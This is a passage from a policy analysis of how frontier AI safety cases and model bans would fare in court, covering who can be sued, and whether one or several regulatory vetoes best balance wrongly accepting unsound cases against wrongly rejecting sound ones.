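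In the EU, a company can challenge a Commission decision before the General Court, normally within about two months. On complex scientific questions, the judges mostly ask whether officials made a manifest error. In December 1998 the EU banned an antibiotic that Pfizer sold for animal feed, because officials feared that resistant bacteria would spread to people. The EU's scientific committee had seen no immediate risk. The court refused to suspend the ban in 1999 and upheld it in September 2002, ruling that officials may act before scientists have fully established a danger, but not on pure speculation.

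The Pfizer judgment would help the Commission defend withdrawing a frontier model on incomplete evidence. But Pfizer waited nearly four years for that judgment, and a frontier model would be long out of date after such a wait.

American courts usually ask whether an agency's decision was arbitrary. According to Mark and Scher, the agency must consider the important aspects of the problem and give an explanation that fits the evidence. A secretary who ignored a rerun of Model A's test would probably lose, while one who compared two conflicting tests and explained which was more reliable would probably win.

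| Decision | What the judges examine | Who must prove the point | Does the ban hold meanwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK prohibition notice | The facts again, including later evidence | The inspector must show a risk | Yes, unless the tribunal suspends it |
| Other UK decisions, by judicial review | Lawfulness, rationality and fair procedure | The challenger | Yes, unless the court suspends it |
| European Commission decision | Law in full, complex science only for manifest error | The challenger | Yes, unless the court suspends it |
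| Final order under the FRONTIER Act | Whether the order is arbitrary or unlawful | The challenger, though the secretary has the burden at the earlier hearing | Yes, unless the court suspends it |

A developer that gets a stop order overturned can sell its model again at once, whereas overturning a licence refusal usually just leads to a new decision by the same agency.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could not disobey a final order and then argue, when the government sought penalties, that the order was invalid. It would have to challenge the order directly, and the court would have 10 days to set a timetable. Asking the secretary to lift the order might be quicker. The secretary would have to answer within 14 days, and lift the order once the developer had met the order's stated conditions.

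### Licensing and prior restraint

In the United States, a developer could also argue that a licensing scheme violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. American judges distrust official bans on speech before it occurs, known as prior restraints, more than punishment afterwards.

The leading case on licensing is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman showed a film in his Baltimore cinema without first submitting it to the state's censors, although the state conceded that they would have approved it. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned his conviction because the scheme gave exhibitors too little protection. The Court held that the censor must bear the burden of proving that the law doesn't protect the film. Within a short fixed time, the censor must either license the film or go to court. Any ban before the court rules must be brief, and the court must rule promptly.

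These rules fit badly with safety cases, which put the burden of proof on the developer. If *Freedman* applied in full, an agency that couldn't tell whether Model A's original score of 31 per cent was genuine would have to let the model go on sale or persuade a judge to block the sale.

Mark and Scher think licensing could survive anyway. They read the later cases as requiring clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court, and as requiring that the government be able to justify its refusals. A rule doesn't need these safeguards if it is neutral about content and regulates only the time, place or manner of speech. A requirement that developers protect their weights from theft looks neutral, but a ban on explaining how to make a pathogen depends on what the model says, so a court might uphold it only if it was narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest.

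Mark and Scher expect a well-drafted rule could pass even this test. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government stop a group from teaching two designated terrorist organisations how to resolve disputes peacefully, even without proof that either was about to attack the United States. They think the risk of AI-assisted biological weapons resembles that case, but that some courts may find loss of control too abstract.

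The FRONTIER Act's deadlines and hearing would help it in court, but a judge could not review the evidence until an order became final. The bill preserves claims that its emergency powers are themselves unconstitutional. It is less clear whether a developer could immediately argue that a particular order violated its right to free speech.

### Are model weights speech?

These limits apply only if the First Amendment covers what the regulator is restricting, which could be a model's answers or its weights. Barthold (2026), who works for the think tank TechFreedom, argues in *AI and the First Amendment* that AI output is speech, and that protecting it is better than letting the government decide what models may say. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that a person creates with a model, much as they protect other speech made with tools.

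A federal judge in Florida was more hesitant in May 2025, saying she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the output of a Character.AI chatbot was speech. The mother of a boy who had killed himself after long conversations with the chatbot was suing the company.

The legal status of weights is even less certain. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not weights, which are numbers that instruct a machine. They compare weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, and write that a federal appeals court declined to protect object code in *Bernstein*, a 1999 encryption case.

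That overstates the precedent. Judge Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, points out that the *Bernstein* court expressed no opinion on object code because it had no evidence about the code's expressive uses. In 2001 another appeals court treated object code as speech when programmers used it to communicate with each other, but it upheld the restriction in that case.

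Krause's case concerned a Texas company that publishes files for 3D-printing guns. New Jersey had made it a crime to distribute such files to people in the state who were not registered or licensed gun manufacturers. Krause and her colleagues ruled in February 2026 that the First Amendment covers code only when its particular use expresses ideas. Judges must consider the type of code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, its purpose, and what it communicates. The company lost because its complaint did not explain these things. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026), the ruling still improved technology companies' chances, because the court accepted that the First Amendment can protect code.

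Under this approach, a company that keeps Model A's weights on its own servers and sells access would have a weak claim that the weights are speech. A university laboratory that publishes weights so other scientists can study how a model works would have a stronger one. The laboratory's stronger claim is awkward for a regulator, because nobody can recall weights after publication.

Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers code that communicates, even if it shows no further signs of expressiveness. New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November (U.S. Supreme Court, *No. 26-184*, 2026). The Court has not yet said whether it will hear the case.

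In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing scheme for weights, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. This is sensible, since developers should get decision deadlines, written reasons and quick hearings anyway. The burden of proof is the difficult part. One compromise would require the developer to prove its case to the agency, but require the government to justify a refusal if the developer goes to court.

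### Why Congress would probably have to act

A president would struggle to create a licensing system without Congress. Under the major questions doctrine, the Supreme Court expects clear authority from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court rejected a plan to shift electricity generation away from coal because Congress had not clearly authorised it. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), judges have also stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of the statutes they administer.

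Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency has authority to license frontier models in general. The standards institute that houses CAISI is not a regulator. The Defense Production Act, which the Biden administration relied on for its 2023 executive order on AI, exists mainly to secure supplies for national defence, so it would be a weak basis for keeping products off the market.

The government could reply that export-control law already lets it restrict models on national security grounds, an area where judges tend to give officials more freedom. That argument is much stronger for keeping a model from a foreign army than for permanently running a system that checks whether models can help amateurs make pathogens. An express statute would also save time, because without one, any developer whose model was rejected would start by challenging the agency's authority.

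### When a rejection becomes evidence

Suppose a court suspends the ban on Model A, and a year later somebody uses the model to make a pathogen. Victims who sue for negligence must normally show that the developer failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable danger. The rejection letter would show that the developer knew about the 55 per cent result and when it found out. In many states, the letter could also help persuade a jury to award punitive damages for consciously ignoring a danger.

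The letter alone would not be enough for victims to win the case. A regulator may reject a safety case because a document is incomplete, which doesn't show that the model is dangerous. Victims would also have to show that Model A made a difference, and the developer would blame the person who made the pathogen. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) notes that nuclear operators with inadequate security can be liable for harm caused by third parties, and would apply the same principle to AI companies.

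A developer could not defend itself just by showing that its competitors ran the same tests. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which an American court faulted a tugboat's owner for not having a working radio, although most tugs didn't carry one. A radio cost little compared with the cargo that was lost. Repeating a laboratory test with web search would also cost little compared with the cost of an epidemic. By the same reasoning, a jury could consider voluntary safety standards even if no statute required them.

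Kierans and colleagues expect good documentation to reduce a responsible developer's liability. But employees might leave their doubts out of that documentation if lawyers warn them that a jury could read it. A legislature could keep candid internal criticism out of damages suits while letting victims use the test results and the regulator's decision. American law already keeps the conclusions of official air-accident reports out of such suits.

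### Should acceptance protect a developer?

The Supreme Court reached opposite conclusions in two cases about medical products. In 1996 a doctor treating Charles Riegel inflated a Medtronic balloon catheter beyond the pressure limit on its label, and it burst. Riegel sued over the catheter's design and labelling, among other things. The FDA had approved the catheter through its strictest process, in which reviewers spent an average of about 1,200 hours on each application.

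In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court ruled 8–1 that Riegel could not sue under state law by claiming that the approved device should have been safer. Congress had barred states from setting device safety requirements that differed from or added to the federal ones, and the Court counted the duties that juries enforce as requirements. Patients can still sue a manufacturer that broke the federal rules.

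A year later, the Court decided *Wyeth v. Levine*. Diana Levine, a musician, had lost her forearm to gangrene after a clinician injected an anti-nausea drug by a risky method. The FDA had approved Wyeth's label, which warned about the danger but did not forbid the method. The Court let Levine keep an award of more than $6 million because Congress had not barred such suits over prescription drugs and Wyeth could have strengthened its warning without waiting for the FDA.

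Congress could decide whether acceptance of an AI safety case bars lawsuits, and it should do so expressly. The best argument for barring them is Justice Antonin Scalia's in *Riegel*, that a jury sees the patient injured by a medical device but not the patients it helped, and so may demand changes that do more harm than good. Similarly, a developer that had satisfied federal experts might withhold a useful medical model for fear of jury verdicts in fifty states.

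But frontier models are more like Wyeth's drug. A developer will often learn about a new jailbreak before the regulator does, and can usually change a filter within days. If acceptance of its safety case protected it from lawsuits, the developer would have less reason to act on what it learned. Reviews of AI models are also much less thorough than the FDA's strictest process. In 1996 the Supreme Court refused to protect the maker of a device from lawsuits when the FDA had cleared the device through its easier route, which took about 20 hours on average. Britain's AI Security Institute had three working days to review Opus 4.6, and a review like that shouldn't give a developer more protection than the device maker got.

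A jury should hear that the regulator accepted the safety case but should still be able to find the developer negligent. It would be reasonable to spare the developer punitive damages if it had disclosed everything and met every condition, as several states already do for makers of approved drugs. Kierans and colleagues suggest linking certification to a cap on liability, as in nuclear power, though they acknowledge that capping payments does not limit the actual harm.

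Legislators have considered several ways to protect developers from liability. In 2025, an early version of California's SB 813 would have given developers a defence in injury suits if a private body had certified them. The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, proposed conditional immunity for developers when professionals such as doctors used their products.

The FRONTIER Act gives evaluators broad immunity, but the summary from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office mentions none for developers. The bill would override state rules on safety disclosures, audits and incident reports while preserving generally applicable laws, so ordinary negligence suits should survive. But a developer might cite *Riegel* to argue that a verdict against it for failing to warn the public amounts to a state disclosure rule. Congress could settle the question by adding a sentence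 that preserves injury suits.

### Can anyone sue the reviewer?

People can rarely sue the American government for approving something dangerous, because the law protects officials who exercise judgement on policy. It doesn't protect them when they break a definite rule. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the family of a baby who had caught polio from a vaccine alleged that officials had licensed it without first receiving the required test data. The Supreme Court let that claim go ahead. By the same reasoning, victims might be able to sue a regulator that accepted Model A's safety case without the required test results, but probably not one that received the results and misjudged them.

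Companies seldom recover money for a wrongful refusal either. In 1999 the European Commission blocked the British tour operator Airtours from buying a rival. An EU court annulled the decision in 2002 because of serious errors, but in 2008 it rejected the company's claim for damages. Judges worry that fear of such claims will make officials too timid.

British judges applied similar reasoning to a private reviewer. In 1986 a surveyor for a ship classification society, which certifies that vessels are seaworthy, recommended permanent repairs to the cracked *Nicholas H*, but accepted temporary ones after the shipowners objected. The ship soon sank with cargo worth about $6 million. In 1995 the House of Lords ruled that the society owed the cargo's owners no duty of care, partly because lawsuits might make such bodies defensive. PIP patients such as Elisabeth Schmitt had mixed results when they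 sued the notified body.

The FRONTIER Act protects evaluators more against victims of a catastrophe than against developers. Its immunity covers claims over harm from a catastrophe that has happened. In those cases, an evaluator that met its legal obligations could not be guilty of wilful misconduct, and victims could not demand its documents until it had had a chance to seek dismissal. If an evaluator mistakenly reported that a model was unsafe and the developer lost a $500 million contract, the immunity would not seem to apply, because no catastrophe would have happened, and the developer could sue.

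An evaluator would therefore face less risk of a lawsuit for approving a dangerous model than for criticising a safe one. It might lose its licence for a bad approval, but perhaps only years later, whereas a developer could threaten to sue the day it received a critical report. Congress should protect honest criticism at least as well as honest approval, and let victims sue an evaluator that was grossly careless.

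### Customers, investors and other countries

A business that built its product on Model A might have promised its customers a service it could no longer provide. Its contract with the developer would determine whether it could recover its losses, and software suppliers usually limit how much they will pay. The business should ask for prompt notice of any rejection and help moving to another model before signing that contract.

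Shareholders may not hear about a regulator's doubts in time. The drug company Sanofi told investors that it expected approval of a multiple sclerosis drug without disclosing that the FDA had repeatedly raised concerns about the design of the drug's trials. Investors sued after the FDA refused the drug in December 2013, though the agency approved it a year later. They lost on appeal in 2016, partly because the judges thought sophisticated investors should expect a company and its regulator to have such exchanges. A listed developer such as Anthropic would have trouble concealing a ban on its main product, but it might not have to tell investors that a regulator had returned a safety case for more work.

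A rejection in one country does not bind regulators elsewhere. If the Commission withdrew Model A from the European market, the developer could keep selling it in Brazil. An American order could reach further, because the FRONTIER Act would cover models that a company makes available in foreign commerce. The Act would also bind the company's affiliates, so the developer could not avoid the order by moving its sales to a subsidiary in Singapore. Officials in Brazil could read the published reasons for a final order, but after an unpublished provisional order they might not learn why Model A had been unavailable for six weeks.

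## Is one veto enough, or should several bodies be able to say no?

A second veto is worth having if the second reviewer gathers its own evidence and if accepting an unsound safety case is several times worse than rejecting a sound one. Accepting an unsound case is probably that much worse for frontier AI, because the case can hide a catastrophic risk. Independent evidence is harder to get, since most reviewers depend on what the developer gives them.

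Adding reviewers doesn't always increase control, because some proposals would keep a model on sale unless two or three bodies all agreed to stop it.

### The two errors

A decision-maker can err by accepting an unsound safety case or rejecting a sound one. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), the economists Sah and Stiglitz studied how an organisation's structure affects such errors. In an earlier discussion paper (1985), they compared two ways of choosing investment projects. An organisation that requires two reviewers to approve a project accepts fewer bad projects, but also fewer good ones, than one in which either reviewer's approval is enough.

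Suppose developers submit 1,000 safety cases, of which 100 are unsound. Each reviewer rejects 80 per cent of unsound cases and 10 per cent of sound ones, and the reviewers make their mistakes independently. (These rates are invented, because nobody has measured them for AI.)

This example assumes two reviewers who err independently and who each reject 80 per cent of unsound safety cases and 10 per cent of sound ones. If either reviewer can veto a case, they stop 96 per cent of unsound cases (1 − 0.2 × 0.2) and 19 per cent of sound ones (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). If both must reject a case to stop it, they stop 64 per cent of unsound cases (0.8 × 0.8) and 1 per cent of sound ones (0.1 × 0.1).

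| Rule | Unsound cases rejected | Sound cases rejected | Unsound cases accepted, out of 100 | Sound cases rejected, out of 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 80% | 10% | 20 | 90 |
| Either of two can veto | 96% | 19% | 4 | 171 |
| Both must reject | 64% | 1% | 36 | 9 |

### When a second veto pays

Adding a second veto to the first stops 16 more unsound cases and 81 more sound ones. If accepting an unsound case costs A and rejecting a sound one costs R, the second veto pays when:

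16 × A > 81 × R, or A ÷ R > 81 ÷ 16 ≈ 5

If wrongly rejecting Model A would cost its developer and users $200 million, the second veto is worth having when accepting an unsound case costs more than about $1 billion on average. The average would reach that level if one unsound case in 1,000 led to an epidemic costing $1 trillion. That average has to include the many unsound cases that do no harm, because a model can be safe even when the argument for its safety is bad. METR, for example, found part of Anthropic's argument about Opus 4.6 inadequate but still thought the risk was very low.

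Whether a second veto is worthwhile depends heavily on how many cases are unsound. If half of them were, it would be worthwhile even if accepting an unsound case did only 0.6 times as much harm as rejecting a sound one. If one in 100 were unsound, accepting an unsound case would have to do about 56 times as much harm. The consequences of a rejection also matter. Sending a case back for three weeks of tests does much less harm than a ban, so it makes sense to let more bodies return a case than ban a model.

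Each further veto is harder to justify. A third would stop only about three more unsound cases but 73 more sound ones, so it would be worthwhile only if approving an unsound case did more than about 23 times as much harm as rejecting a sound one.

*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) adds the cost of reviews to the calculation. The second reviewer would have to examine the 830 cases that the first accepted. If each review cost a tenth as much as wrongly rejecting a sound case, the break-even ratio would double to about ten.

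### Two reviewers with the same evidence

This assumes that the reviewers make independent mistakes. Suppose instead that both rely on the developer's laboratory test of Model A, which left out web search. Both see a score of 31 per cent and accept the case. If the first reviewer misses all 20 unsound cases because of flawed tests that the second reviewer also relies on, the second reviewer catches none of them.

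The second veto could then do more harm than good. If both reviewers miss the same unsound cases but raise different false alarms, the second rejects 81 more sound cases without catching any more unsound ones. If they also raise the same false alarms, the second review changes no decisions and wastes money.

The truth is probably somewhere in between. Suppose 15 of the 20 missed faults can't be detected from the developer's file, and the first reviewer overlooked the other five. The second reviewer would catch nearly all of those five, but the break-even ratio would rise from about 5 to about 17.

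A second reviewer should therefore run its own tests with its own tools and conduct its own interviews with the developer's employees. If a legislature gives two bodies vetoes but lets both work from the developer's file, the second review adds little to the first.

### Layers of approval at NASA and the FDA

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, had warned that cold weather could stop the rubber seals from working. NASA managers challenged the warning, and Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers and approved the launch. The senior NASA officials who made the final decision never heard about the original objection.

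The political scientist Martin Landau had argued that duplication can make government more reliable. *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (Heimann 1993) extended his work to cover both approving something unsafe and rejecting something safe, and applied it to NASA before and after the accident. Adding a second office helps prevent missed launches if either office can approve a launch alone, and helps prevent unsafe launches if both must approve.

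NASA had several layers of approval for the Challenger launch, but officials can't veto a launch over a problem they haven't heard about. A body with a veto also needs funding that doesn't come from the people it checks. CAIB, the board that investigated the 2003 loss of the shuttle Columbia, found that NASA's human space flight programme had funded the agency's early reliability office, which had disappeared from the organisation chart by 1963. The board recommended a technical authority funded directly by headquarters, with no responsibility for schedules or costs.

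*Acceptable Risks* (Heimann, 1997) compares NASA with the FDA's handling of new AIDS drugs. Politicians tell both agencies not to hold up important technology, while the public expects them to prevent every major accident. AIDS patients protested outside the FDA in 1988 because people were dying while they waited for drugs, and the agency created faster routes to approval. Those patients knew that a wrong rejection could harm them, but people who would have benefited from a wrongly rejected AI model may never find out. An AI regulator would therefore hear about wrong rejections mainly from developers.

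We can't determine how many accidents an extra approval prevents by comparing two agencies. But the decision to launch Challenger is good evidence that objections raised at one layer of approval can fail to reach the next. An AI developer's internal reviewers should be able to send their objections directly to the outside reviewer.

### Does a second reviewer make the first one careless?

In one version of Sah and Stiglitz's model, reviewers choose how strict to be. When a project needs two approvals, it is rational for each reviewer to be less strict than one whose approval is enough alone, because the other reviewer also checks the project. This leads them to reject fewer good projects.

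Their reviewers all want the organisation to do well, but real reviewers may just want to save effort. In *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, Ting (2003) criticised earlier models of duplicate agencies for treating each agency's behaviour as fixed, which ignores the temptation to let the other agency do the work.

On the figures above, two vetoes would catch no more unsound cases than one careful reviewer if each reviewer's detection rate fell from 80 to about 55 per cent. There is no good evidence on how much less careful reviewers of AI safety cases would become, but QinetiQ's endorsement of the Nimrod safety case without a proper examination shows that reviewers can become careless.

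One precaution is to make reviewers record their conclusions before they see each other's. Officials could then compare the findings and would notice if one reviewer was never the first to find anything.

### How the combinations would work

Suppose an internal reviewer and an outside reviewer can each veto a safety case. If both reviews are real and independent, the internal reviewer turns back 80 of 100 unsound cases and 90 of 900 sound ones. The outside reviewer then receives the remaining 20 unsound cases and 810 sound ones, and rejects 16 of the unsound cases and 81 of the sound ones. About five in six of its rejections would be mistakes, so developers would have reason to complain even if the second veto did more good than harm. But if the internal review is a formality, the outside reviewer is effectively the only one. Developers should tell the outside reviewer how many cases they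 turned back internally and why, so that it can judge whether the internal review is real.

When an evaluator advises and an agency decides, the result depends on which cases the agency examines. If it examines only those the evaluator has criticised, it can correct false alarms but will never catch a fault that the evaluator missed. Both must reject a safety case to stop the model, so 36 of the 100 unsound cases get through. The emergency powers in the FRONTIER Act could work like this in practice, because the commerce secretary could act without a referral from an evaluator but might have little other information. To catch faults that the evaluator missed, the agency needs to examine favourable reports too.

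When an agency must persuade a court to block a developer, the judge is another body that has to say no. If Anthropic's leaked draft bill became law and the Commerce Department went to court only when an evaluator found an imminent catastrophic risk, the evaluator, the department and the judge would all have to agree. Three independent reviewers with the error rates above would all reject only 51 of the 100 unsound cases and about one of the 900 sound ones. A judge would probably agree with the agency more often than an independent reviewer would, because both would see much of the same evidence.

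*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that Anthropic's draft bill would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Hashim has a point, because in June a letter from one cabinet secretary was enough, although a court might have found that letter unlawful. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it would revise the draft after safety advocates objected, but the wording Anthropic called imprecise concerned state laws. The temporary restriction in Anthropic's June framework would let one body stop a model for a short time, but a longer ban would need two.

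Suppose five countries with independent reviewers each decide whether Model A may go on sale. If its safety case is unsound, there is only a 33 per cent chance that all five will reject it, so at least one will probably allow it. The countries that keep the model out can protect their residents from some harms, such as bad medical advice from a chatbot, but not from an epidemic that somebody starts elsewhere with the model's help.

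If the developer will release only one version worldwide, and only with every country's permission, the strictest regulator decides for everyone. A sound case would then have a 41 per cent chance of being rejected by at least one regulator. Regulators could reduce both problems by sharing test results, as long as each repeats the most important tests.

A veto over development reaches further than a veto over sales. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Florida has sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. If Florida succeeded, one state could hold up a model for customers everywhere. The FRONTIER Act would override only some state laws, so its effect on a case like Florida's would depend on which law the state relied on.

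Congress could also create overlapping federal vetoes by passing both the FRONTIER Act and Lieu and Moran's bill, each of which would let a different department stop a model. It would have to reconcile the two bills first, because the FRONTIER Act rules out other federal routes for addressing imminent catastrophic risks.

### Who should settle a disagreement?

Two reviewers with these error rates would disagree about 194 of the 1,000 cases, of which 32 would be unsound. All 194 would be rejected if either reviewer could veto a case, and accepted if rejection required both. If a third reviewer decided only the disputed cases, the three would accept about 10 unsound cases, compared with 20 for a single reviewer, and reject about 25 sound ones, compared with 90. Letting either of the first two veto would be better than adding the third only if accepting an unsound case were more than about 23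 times as bad as rejecting a sound one.

In that calculation, reviewers can only say yes or no. In practice they can also explain why, and who should settle a dispute depends on what it is about. If one reviewer thinks Model A's score is too low because the test left out web search, a third team should rerun the test. If both accept the new score but disagree about how much risk of an epidemic is tolerable, a public official should decide, because more testing won't help. The developer shouldn't settle either kind of dispute, because it could choose the more convenient opinion.

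### Should an override be public?

When officials overrule a reviewer, they should say so and give their reasons. In November 2020, the FDA's outside advisers voted heavily against the evidence for aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug. The agency approved it anyway in June 2021 because it reduced a protein in the brain, and the FDA thought that reduction was reasonably likely to predict a benefit. Three advisers resigned. The approval stood, but because the vote and the FDA's reasoning were public, doctors and insurers could judge the dispute for themselves, and Medicare later restricted coverage mostly to patients in clinical trials.

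The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, is less open about disagreements. An evaluator's referral of an imminent risk is only "for consideration", and the section on evaluators doesn't require the secretary to explain a decision not to act. Developers would have to publish an evaluator's regular reports, but not the supplemental reports in which it withdraws an earlier favourable finding, and the public couldn't use freedom of information law to get those from the under secretary. State attorneys general could opt in to receive both kinds of report, so at least some other officials could learn of the disagreement.

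The current federal review of frontier models is even more secretive. A non-profit watchdog has sued the Trump administration for information about what the group calls a "secret de facto regulatory regime" (Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*).

Officials could publish the reviewer's recommendation, their own decision and their reasons for it, and let the reviewer add a short reply, while keeping dangerous technical details secret. They should do the same when they follow a reviewer's advice to reject a model. If only overrides attract public scrutiny, nervous officials will rarely override the reviewer, who will then have, in effect, a veto that the legislature didn't grant.
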